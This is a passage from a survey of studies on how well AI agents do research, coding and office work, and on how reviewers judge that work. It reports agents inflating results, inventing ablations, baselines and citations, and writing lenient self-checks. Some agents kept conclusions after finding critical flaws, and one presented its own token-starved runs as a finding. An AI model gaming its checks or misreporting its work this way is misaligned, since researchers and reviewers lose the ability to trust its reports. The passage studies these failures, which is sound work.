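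The failures are also becoming less common, at least in physics. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in both the Codex rerun and InnovationEval, passed 7.1 percent of its attempts in FrontierPhysics. Opus 5.5 passed nearly four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol and almost three times as many as its own predecessor, Opus 5. The shadow evaluations used models that are now well behind the best. But the physics tasks have known numerical answers and fixed criteria, so better results there may not carry over fully to a question that nobody has answered.

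Findings differ most clearly on how honestly agents report their results. In the shadow evaluations, the agents withdrew attractive early claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent, which was told to check their work, caught every case. In InnovationEval, both agents inflated their results. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) reports that 114 of 135 AI-written papers failed an integrity check.

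Having a target probably explains part of this. InnovationEval's agents had a number to beat and could easily raise their own by repeating runs. The agents in the shadow evaluations could finish with a negative result and still deliver a paper. Kirgis and colleagues also defined reward hacking narrowly, counting only papers that win a high score by deceiving the reviewer with an unsupported claim. Some of their coauthors thought that settling early on a negative result was not so different from that.

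## Does an AI-written paper that passes review hold up?

Reviewers have accepted some AI-written papers despite faults like these. In the best-known case, the team behind the AI Scientist, the pipeline that turns an idea into a complete paper, submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold. *Nature* published the team's account of the system in 2026.

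### The papers that passed

A workshop is a smaller meeting attached to a conference, and this one accepted 70 percent of its submissions. At that rate, three average submissions would have a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would typically get in. One out of three is slightly worse than that, though three papers are too few to conclude much.

People also chose what the reviewers would see. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports that the team picked three promising ideas from 40 the system had generated. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) adds that the team then picked the most promising complete output to submit.

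Zochi, a system from Intology, had a paper at the main ACL conference in 2025, which is much harder to get into than a workshop. But Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, count Intology's papers among those that people had partly edited by hand.

Trehan and Chopra, of the research group Lossfunk, describe in unusual detail what such help involves. They built a pipeline of six agents, which proposed ideas by combining pairs of published papers. After consulting the researchers who wrote those papers, they pursued four ideas, and three failed. In one of the failures, training hit a time limit with 1 percent of the steps done, and the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one. The agents also ran a comparison even though their baseline performed 95 percent below its published level, which made the comparison meaningless.

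The fourth idea became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that requires AI systems as first authors and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The paper reports that a technique for catching a model's made-up answers does not reliably catch jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Two AI reviewers and one human reviewer gave it a borderline accept, and a third AI reviewer gave it a strong accept. It also passed the organizers' check of its code.

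People had intervened at several points. The agents did not notice that some of the experiment's output was degenerate until a person stepped in. Trehan and Chopra then edited the text with Claude in two rounds, first to make it flow and then to tone down overly optimistic claims. On the conference's form they rated the writing as at least 95 percent AI, which may be fair as a share of the words. But one reviewer praised the paper's open discussion of its limitations, to which the second round of editing probably contributed. The acceptance is therefore evidence of what this pipeline can do with two attentive researchers watching it.

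### How much an acceptance proves

Even for papers by people, acceptance depends a good deal on who happens to review them. NeurIPS measured this twice, by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back over the 2014 experiment, which they had run themselves. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report on a larger repeat in 2021:

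| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had run its reviews again. The reviews still carry information, since committees that accepted papers at random, at the 2021 rate, would have rejected 77 percent of each other's choices. Some of the disagreement is over papers that could fairly have gone either way, and Beygelzimer and colleagues put the 2021 disagreement at 16 percent after allowing for those. But on 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

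Reviewers seem better at spotting bad papers than good ones. Cortes and Lawrence counted citations to the 2014 papers after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores did not predict citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, higher scores went with more citations. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but if the pattern holds for AI-written papers, a clear rejection is stronger evidence about a paper's quality than a narrow acceptance.

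Selection makes an acceptance weaker still. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the one that gets in. If each of *n* papers independently has a chance *p* of acceptance, then:

> chance of at least one acceptance = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each paper has a 20 percent chance of acceptance, a little below NeurIPS's 2021 acceptance rate of 26 percent, then ten submissions have about an 89 percent chance (1 − 0.8^10) of producing at least one acceptance. A much better system, whose papers each have a 50 percent chance, would almost certainly get at least one of ten accepted. An announcement that "one of our papers was accepted" is therefore almost equally likely with either system. If each system had submitted only one paper, announced in advance, the better system would have been two and a half times as likely to succeed.

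The 89 percent is somewhat too high, because papers from one system tend to share faults and fail together. But a reader can't do the calculation without knowing how many papers a developer submitted and how many drafts it threw away first.

### What reviewers usually don't see

Conference reviewers mostly read the text and assume that the experiments happened. Miyai and colleagues found that this assumption is unsafe with agents. Their system, Jr. AI Scientist, starts from a published paper and its code, tries to improve the method, and writes up the result. It produced six papers for each of three starting papers, and the team chose one from each set of six to publish.

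An automated reviewer called DeepReviewer gave the three chosen papers an average of 5.75 out of 10, compared with 4.5 for two papers by Zochi and 2.75 for three by the second version of the AI Scientist. The team did not choose the papers by score alone. One member had compared the drafts with the code and results, and for one starting paper, some drafts scored higher than the chosen one but contained more false numbers and claims.

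The system's own revision process shows how that can happen. When an AI reviewer complained that a draft had too few ablations, which are experiments that remove parts of a method to see which matter, the writing agent often invented some, and the score went up. Forbidding this in the instructions was not enough. Giving the agent a well-organized summary of the real results helped more, because it then had real findings to report. Even so, two of the three chosen papers describe minor experiments that never took place. Miyai and colleagues point out that such inventions tend to be in the supporting analyses rather than the main results, where a reader would be more likely to notice them.

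Sometimes the agent did run the experiment, but the improvement it found wasn't real. One of the starting papers was about telling images of familiar categories from images of unfamiliar ones. The usual test code for this task feeds the method one batch of images at a time, and each batch contains only familiar or only unfamiliar images. The agent often wrote methods that adjusted each image's score using statistics of the whole batch. Since every image in a batch has the same correct answer, those statistics help reveal it. A specialist would see the mistake at once, but the paper would show only a better score.

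The team submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, which rejected them. The AI reviewers found the work technically sound but criticized its small improvements, limited novelty and missing comparisons with other methods. This was a harder test than it sounds, because most of the papers the conference accepted had some human involvement.

**ResearchArena compared reviews with and without the evidence.** In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 papers in 13 areas of computer science, with only brief guidelines for each stage. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that reads only the paper, scored them on ICLR's 0-to-10 scale. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to the code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers went through each paper and its files together.

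| | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from the paper alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Score with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Results or settings differ from the files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| False or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |

Judged on the paper alone, Claude Code's work looks about as good as a typical human submission to ICLR, which scores 5.42. But the automated reviewer can barely tell good submissions from bad ones. It gave an average of 5.59 to 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to 100 that ICLR had rejected, while human reviewers gave the same two groups 6.54 and 5.02. Zhang and colleagues also read the automated reviews and labeled each as an accept or a reject. By those labels, the system had in effect accepted 52 percent of the papers that ICLR rejected.

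Scores fell for all three agents once the reviewers could see the files. However, the reviewers with access were different systems with different guidelines, so they may simply have been stricter. The researchers' own inspection is better evidence, because checking a paper's numbers against the results file requires little judgment. The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers would get into a top conference.

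Honest reporting also did not always make a paper useful. Codex's papers rarely misstated anything, but many were labeled as pilot studies with little data. Kimi Code planned more than twice as many experiments per paper and often reported baselines it had never run. More computing power did not help Codex. Its average score with code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26 when it had eight H100 chips instead of one smaller GPU, with a matching time budget.

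### Questions from national laboratories

The models in ResearchArena are several generations old. Welleck and his colleagues tested newer ones in *Into the Unknown*, on 15 questions from ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed an unpublished follow-up to one of their own papers, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate, and listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The agents got the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. They had no time limit, and the scaffold sent incomplete submissions back up to five times.

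A paper had to pass on integrity, completeness and the scientist's own conditions for success. None of the 135 papers passed on all three, and 114 failed on integrity. The most common problems were a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68).

These totals hide a large difference between models. The table counts papers out of 15 for each of the three best, and out of 90 for the rest together:

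| Model | Met every integrity condition | Met at least 90% of integrity conditions | Met at least 90% of success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Six others | 0 | 0 | 2 |

None of the 135 papers passed, partly because a single missed condition fails a paper. In 128 cases the agent left out a required file or record, such as a dated plan or the log for each seed, which a scientist might forgive if the result were interesting. But 83 papers also missed the scientific targets, and even with a tenth of the conditions waived, the best model met the success conditions only four times in 15.

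Many failures came from checks the agents wrote for themselves. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two sizes, but left the smaller size out of the script that launched the experiments. It then based its completeness check on the script's list instead of the plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on that result in later reviews. Welleck and his colleagues read the records of 64 runs and found overly lenient self-checking in 58.

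The scientists wrote the conditions, but GPT-6 Astra applied them as judge, and it also wrote the papers that did best. To see whether this mattered, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, regraded 30 of the papers on integrity with a model from a different company. The second model ranked the companies in the same order but passed twice as many papers. If it were equally lenient on the whole set, about 42 papers would pass instead of 21, and more than two-thirds would still fail. On this small sample, the ranking looks reasonably reliable, but the exact number of failures depends on the judge.

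### Five runs with nothing left out

Fujimura, at Otsuma Women's University in Japan, removed the selection effect by promising to report every run. He let the agent, which ran GPT-6.1 Sol, choose its own question. The instructions required it to start from recent technologies, but only suggested societal problems that it could study with open data. In each run, the agent wrote about 15 candidate questions, had another model criticize the best five, and chose one. It then had 12 hours to produce a draft on a laptop. A reviewer running Claude Opus 5.5 reran each study from its files, and the agent then had two hours to respond.

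The series consists of a pilot run and four preregistered runs, meaning Fujimura fixed the plan in advance. He departed from it once, as he discloses, when he decided after seeing three results to count the pilot and drop the planned fifth run. Each of the five runs produced a complete paper, with no advice on the research from a person.

The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers of every first draft, but still asked for major revisions to four of them. The most serious problem was in a study of whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to match wetlands with similar flooding patterns, beyond what ordinary map data can do. The draft's abstract reported an improvement, but the agent had also run a control with the summaries randomly shuffled, and this changed the result by just as much. The agent had written a rule for this situation before it saw the results, but had not applied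 it. After the review, it rewrote the conclusion to say that the study had not established any benefit.

Two more AI models, which saw only the final papers, then judged whether each was good enough for a workshop with a 70 percent acceptance rate. Gemini 4 Argon answered yes in all ten of its reviews. Muse Wonder answered yes in three and "borderline" in seven. Neither gave any paper a clear yes for a leading conference. In 19 of the 20 reviews, the model judged that a reader could have partly predicted the main answer from the study's design.

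The agent completed all five runs, which is good evidence that such an agent can reliably produce a paper that someone else can rerun. The quality of the papers is much less clear, because no person has reviewed them yet. Claude also drafted the report on the series from the records, though Fujimura reviewed the full text.

### What an AI reviewer can certify

An AI reviewer that reads only the paper can find unclear explanations, missing comparisons and overstated conclusions, but it cannot tell whether an experiment took place. It can do more with access to the files, but the obvious check of searching them for each number in the paper is nearly useless.

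Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace 256 numbers from 18 of the *Into the Unknown* papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. An example in the short-texts job would be reporting the loss from a badly tuned early run as the baseline's final result. A simple search accepts 87 to 95 percent of these misplaced numbers.

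They wrote a program that also checks whether the words around a number fit the place where that number appears in the files. It was right in 78 of the 85 cases where it certified a number. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were also correct, so a failure to certify is a reason for a person to look, not evidence of misconduct. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct numbers but also accepted about three times as many misplaced ones.

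Rerunning the code is a stronger check than tracing numbers, and Fujimura's reviewer did it for every draft. A rerun can confirm that the code produces the reported results, but not that it measures the right thing. For example, Jr. AI Scientist's batch statistics would give the same inflated score on every rerun, and a reviewer would have to know how the field arranges its test images to see why the score was inflated.

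## How far is work that passes its checks from work someone can use?

Even when a rerun succeeds, someone still has to decide whether to rely on the code. Open-source maintainers routinely make this decision when they choose whether to merge a contributor's proposed change, called a pull request, into the official code. They are responsible for the change afterwards, so they consider more than whether it works. Benchmarks for coding agents usually use automatic tests instead of maintainers' judgment. Having a reviewer assess the same code helps measure how much the tests miss.

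### Would a maintainer accept the code?

METR first made this comparison with a model that is now long out of date. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues came from METR's trial of whether AI speeds up experienced developers, and they had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. One issue required a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji made of several characters. The agent never saw the tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

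The agent's code passed those tests in 38 percent of runs. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to merge:

| Fault | Submissions that failed the tests (11) | Submissions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting errors | 73% | 75% |
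| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every submission had at least three of the five faults. Faults outside the core function were about as common in code that passed the tests as in code that failed them. One of the four passing submissions still had a fault in its core function.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole job. By Brooks's ninefold estimate, far more work would remain, but here the surrounding product already existed. The 26-minute figure is a rough guess based on four submissions, made by people who had not written the original code. Both projects have unusually high standards, so the same code might have needed less repair elsewhere.

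METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study, in which four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written for 95 past issues. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 issues from 12 projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change. The tasks were small, with the original human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

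Maintainers disagree with each other, as conference reviewers do. To measure this, METR included 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore treats 68 percent as a perfect score. If maintainers would merge a model's changes for 34 percent of the issues, its adjusted score is 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the share of the agents' work that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. Before the adjustment, the agents passed the tests on about 56 percent of the issues on average, and maintainers would have merged changes for about 21 percent. Maintainers would therefore have merged about 37 percent of the agents' changes that passed, compared with 68 percent of the human-written changes.

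This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, which had one attempt, whereas most human developers revise a change after the maintainers comment on it. METR does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable code, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. But the study also favored the agents in one way, because METR told the maintainers not to reject a change for lacking its own tests. In the 2025 study, all four passing submissions lacked them.

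The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others passed the tests but broke code elsewhere in the project or did not solve the issue. Newer models' failures tended to be less serious. Claude Opus 4 passed review barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

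It is unclear whether the gap between passing and merging is closing. Across all five models, the merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR considers this weak evidence. When it counted only the best models available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study, Sonnet 4.5, is also now several generations old.

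Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular solution, so a different valid solution may fail. METR looked for such cases by showing the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests. The changes covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of them. On this benchmark, the tests were too lenient much more often than they were too strict.

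### Rebuilding a whole program

A 17-line fix fits into a structure that someone else designed. Two newer benchmarks instead ask an agent to write an entire program that behaves exactly like an existing one. The agent can run the original and read its documentation but cannot see its source code, so it has to design the structure itself.

*MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether agents can recreate 25 programs, including file utilities, compression tools and interpreters for programming languages. Each program has hundreds to thousands of tests, and the agent solves the task only if its version prints exactly the same output as the original on every test. The agent can run some of the tests at any time, but Epoch AI hides about a third of them so that a program that merely stores the expected answers will fail. Scoring takes place on a separate machine without the original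 program. When Epoch AI explicitly told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

In the best-known result, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests and failed one, an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Under the benchmark's rule, that counts as a failure, although Epoch AI describes the result as near-perfect.

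Opus 4.7 led at the benchmark's launch in mid-2026 with 56 percent, but every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30 percent and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Epoch AI's current leaderboard drops the smallest programs and allows each attempt seven days and 10 billion tokens, so its scores can't be compared with the launch scores.

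*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar challenge, on which models score much lower. Its 200 tasks range from small command-line tools to very large projects such as the video software FFmpeg and the database SQLite. None of the nine models in the original test fully rebuilt any program, and the best passed at least 95 percent of the tests on only 3 percent of the tasks, according to daily.dev's summary of the paper. On the *ProgramBench* leaderboard of 11 May 2026, GPT-5.5 had fully rebuilt one of the 200 programs and passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 27. Those scores are about seven months old, and newer models may do much better.

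The two benchmarks probably differ so much partly because they give agents different feedback and budgets. MirrorCode gives agents example tests to run their code against and lets them spend heavily. One run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. A ProgramBench agent starts with only the program and its documentation, so it has to work out for itself which behavior to check.

**A high partial score can still describe a program that fails often.** Suppose someone uses the rebuilt program in a number of different ways, each as likely to work as a randomly chosen test. The chance that everything works is the pass rate multiplied by itself once for each use:

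| Tests passed | Chance that 10 different uses all work | Chance that 100 all work |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 2,000 of 2,001 | 99.5% | 95% |

A large company that runs the program in hundreds of scripts would therefore find a 95 percent version close to useless as a replacement, but it might be fine for someone who needs three common commands. The calculation also holds only if failures are spread evenly, and often they are not. Someone who never edits dates in gotree would never encounter its one known fault, but that fault might make the whole program useless to someone who edits dates every day.

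Neither benchmark tests whether anyone could maintain the code. The models in ProgramBench tended to put a whole program into a single file, unlike the human developers. That doesn't affect the score, but it would matter to anyone who later had to find a bug. METR's maintainers rejected many working changes for problems of this kind.

In these benchmarks, the agent can also use the original program to settle any question about what the new one should do, down to the wording of the error messages. Most people who write a brief cannot provide such a complete reference. Agents may also have an advantage because the originals are open-source and the models have probably seen some of their code in training. Epoch AI doubts that memory explains most of the results, since agents rebuilt some programs that the models showed no sign of having memorized and failed to rebuild others that the models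 did seem to have memorized, but it cannot rule out that memory helped.

### Research software that looks right

Scientists often depend on old programs that a small team wrote for a single paper. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects in which research groups used agents to repair, speed up or rewrite such software. Many of the results are impressive. One project, RustQC, combined 15 tools for checking the quality of genetic data into one program, which cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15.5 hours to under 15 minutes.

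Besides measuring speed, the researchers had to establish that the new programs gave correct answers. They tested rustar-aligner, a rewrite of a program that finds where short pieces of genetic code belong in a genome, by running it and the original on 10,000 pieces from yeast. The two gave the same result 99.8 percent of the time. That may be close enough for many purposes, but at that rate, a dataset of 50 million pieces would have more than 90,000 differences. A biologist would have to judge whether those differences could change a conclusion.

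The rewrite of bayesm, a statistics package, shows how an error can survive this kind of comparison. The new version ran 2 to 20 times faster than the original, but the agent had made mistakes in two of the advanced methods. In one of them, it had set a control setting to 1 divided by the intended value. The same method had a separate bug in its calculations, but its output looked reasonable, and earlier tests of agreement with the original had not revealed it.

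The researchers found the bug because they knew about a test called simulation-based calibration and decided to run it. They generated thousands of artificial datasets from known values and had the program estimate those values from the data. For each dataset, the program returned a range of plausible answers, and the researchers recorded where the true value ranked among them. If a program is correct, the true value should land in every position about equally often. The ranks were lopsided at first and evened out after the researchers fixed the bug.

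According to The Decoder, people set the goals, standards and tests in all of these projects, and agents wrote most of the code. Much of the effort therefore moved from programming to checking. Philip Ewels, who led RustQC, calls agents "eloquent, convincing, and confidently wrong in ways that are easy to miss". He never let them judge the accuracy of their own work and built a separate set of tests instead. On hifiasm, a program that assembles genomes from fragments, the researcher set aside some data for validation before asking GPT-5.5 to make the program faster. The model's changes cut the running time by nearly 15 percent.

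A correct and faster program may still go unused. FastQC is a tool for checking the quality of genetic data. Its author declined to replace it with a rewrite in a different programming language, so the team behind the rewrite added its improvements to the original. The original then ran three times as fast, the same speedup as the rewrite, and the author didn't have to maintain unfamiliar code. Rewrites that are easy to produce can also split a program's users between versions and leave each version with fewer experienced maintainers.

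The field report is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. It looks back at finished projects, relies on participants' accounts, and does not claim to be representative. OpenAI also sells one of the agents, so one would expect the report to understate the difficulties, if anything, which makes its emphasis on checking more convincing. But some of the models were already old when the report came out, and one participant attributes the failure of an early-2025 attempt at his project to the models available then.

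### Office work

Most professional work has neither a set of tests nor an original to copy. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested agents on their own organization's work and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the information a new hire would get. It had one attempt, with no human help.

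The best two models in that October test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because they would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a person had submitted it. They also warn that the score doesn't mean agents are 65 percent of the way to automation, since the requirements they meet may be the easy ones. For example, agents could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments.

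In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Every number in such a report could be accurate, so a program that checked them against the logs would miss the mistake. To catch it, a reader has to ask why so many runs produced no answer.

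Hong repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those two lead Epoch AI's general index of model capability, but they and the other four fell short of the employee standard. Epoch AI is one small organization judging its own work, and it may be stricter about charts and prose than many employers.

Two companies have found a similar pattern in other professions. The software company Rox tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that most of the leading models scored between 85 and 91 percent on average but fully completed only about 30 percent of the tasks. If a task has ten independent requirements and an agent has an 88 percent chance of meeting each, it meets all ten only 28 percent of the time. At 65 percent, it would do so about once in 75 attempts.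 Real requirements are not independent, but an average score will still be higher than the share of work that needs no repair.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* covers 50 tax assignments with messy client records. The top-scoring model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, meets at least 95 percent of the requirements in 10.8 percent of its attempts. Surge AI sells training data and expert labor to AI developers, so it benefits when tests show that models have more to learn, but one of its examples is still convincing.

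In a case reported by Surge AI (2026), a client who had moved out of her condo asked an agent whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. The agent correctly found that she could use a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains on either date. To qualify, an owner must have lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. The client moved out in August 2024, so she will stop qualifying around the end of August 2027. The agent answered the question in the brief but did not mention this deadline. The client's real need was to keep the tax break, and home sales are often delayed, so a good accountant would have warned her.

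Older results from freelance projects suggest that agents' work failed more often because it was poor than because it was incomplete or malformed. A reader's comment on Hong and colleagues' article quotes figures from the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on 240 real freelance projects. When GPT-5 was a leading model, the best agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects to an acceptable standard. About 46 percent of the failures were below professional quality, and another 36 percent were incomplete or malformed. Current models would probably do better, and malformed files are likely to be easier to eliminate than mediocre work, because a program can detect them.

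Agents produce usable work on some tasks. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI has now partly automated chart-making in its daily work. In February, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand his tasks to AI, but it failed at all of them. He predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

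## Why do agents stop short of a finished result?

Agents can now produce running code and complete reports, but the people who would rely on the work still reject much of it. Researchers have suggested several explanations. The brief may leave out requirements, or errors may build on one another. The agent may misjudge which results matter, stick with a failing approach, or have a poor sense of time and budget. Its training may have rewarded only tasks that a program can check, or its scaffold may hinder it. Several of these explanations can be true at once, but they need different remedies.

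### Where the runs go wrong

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the broadest diagnosis in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They collected 5,878 published papers, dropped those that required laboratory work or private data, and built 100 tasks in seven fields of science. Each task gives the agent the earlier findings and what remained unexplained, but withholds the paper's method and result. Thirty tasks have a number to beat, and the other 70 have no score.

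Eight combinations of a model and a scaffold attempted each task once, which produced 800 runs averaging 92 steps. Experts studied complete runs and drew up a list of 45 kinds of failure. An AI judge with access to the code, data and logs then checked every run against the list. It found about 16 kinds of failure in the average run, and they occurred at every stage:

| Stage | A common failure | Share of runs |
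|---|---|---|
| Planning | Measuring something other than what the task requires | 68.1% |
| Literature search | Searching too narrowly | 54.9% |
| Experiments | Writing code that does not do what the report describes | 72.1% |
| Analysis | Drawing a conclusion that the method cannot support | 77.5% |
| Writing | Claiming too much and hiding negative results | 78.1% |
| Review of its own report | Finding a critical flaw and keeping the conclusion anyway | 82.5% |

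Crashes and other engineering faults made up only 7.9 percent of the failures, partly because the list contains just seven kinds of engineering fault. These kinds also appeared in fewer runs on average, about 18 percent compared with about 39 percent for the other kinds of fault.

Most of these agents got to the end and delivered a report with faults in it, which is evidence against accumulating errors as the main explanation. Ord's constant-failure-rate model treats a task as a series of steps in which any single mistake causes failure. Fei and colleagues class errors that spread from one stage to the next as engineering faults, none of which ranks above 26th of the 45. A bad assumption in the plan can still ruin everything after it without being noticed.

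The percentages are approximate. On 50 runs that experts also labeled, about 85 percent of the failures the judge reported matched the experts' labels, and the judge found about 81 percent of the failures the experts reported. Fei and colleagues don't give the judge's accuracy for each kind of failure, and they are less confident in the group that includes the last row of the table. Still, that failure would be rare only if the judge were wrong most of the time.

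### Finding a fault without repairing it

In 660 of the 800 runs, the agent found a critical problem while reviewing its own report and then delivered the conclusion unchanged. One of these agents compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting the energy a building needs for heating and cooling, and reported that the simple model did 22.4 percent better. But the network had barely learned anything. It explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that more than 60 percent is typical.

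In its review, the agent called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a forecast that repeats the last known value, which takes one line of code. It did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4 percent figure.

Fei and colleagues point out that nothing in the system requires the report to reflect the review. The same model writes both in the same run, and the scaffold accepts the report regardless of the review's findings. A scaffold could instead reject the report until the agent changes either the result or the claim, but they did not test this.

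Repairing a fault also takes far more work than describing it. The agent has to find out why the network failed to learn, rerun the comparison, and perhaps give up its main result. Weakening the claim is much easier, and agents often do that when someone else objects. In Fujimura's wetlands study, the agent withdrew its claimed improvement after a review, and the agents in the shadow evaluations answered criticism mostly with caveats. This makes the paper more accurate but leaves the question unanswered. A gate in the scaffold might have the same effect.

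### Choosing what to work on

An agent that repaired every fault would still waste its time if it chose the wrong experiment. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers scored them. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher was confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers agree with these choices 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed with them 60 percent of the time.

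Even the 60 percent could be luck. A model that guesses on 92 pairs has a standard error of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60 percent on average. But Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5's score rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, which is some evidence against luck. Newer models have not done better. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that two other new models scored near chance.

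Part of the problem is that models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers the question that prompted it. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. That implies it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which both answered the same question. Models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs when Baig and colleagues hid the question.

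A reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough basis for their judgments, since the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web. The test therefore measures quick impressions, and more careful judgments might differ.

*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) went further and had agents run the proposed experiments. Six models each read seven recent papers on language technology. Working alone or as a small team, they proposed five cheap experiments per paper, predicted whether each would pass a threshold they had set, and ranked the five. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

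The auditors and two other AI judges rated 194 of the experiments, or 47 percent, as sound, valuable and new. About three in five experiments from the four larger models met that standard, compared with about one in five from the two smaller models. However, about 44 percent of all the experiments matched one that a model had listed as an obvious follow-up after reading only the paper.

The agents were not as good at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice matched the auditors' favorite more often than a random pick would, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment they had written down first. Their forecasts were not measurably more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the model given only the paper and the five proposals. The study covered only seven papers, so it could easily have missed a small advantage.

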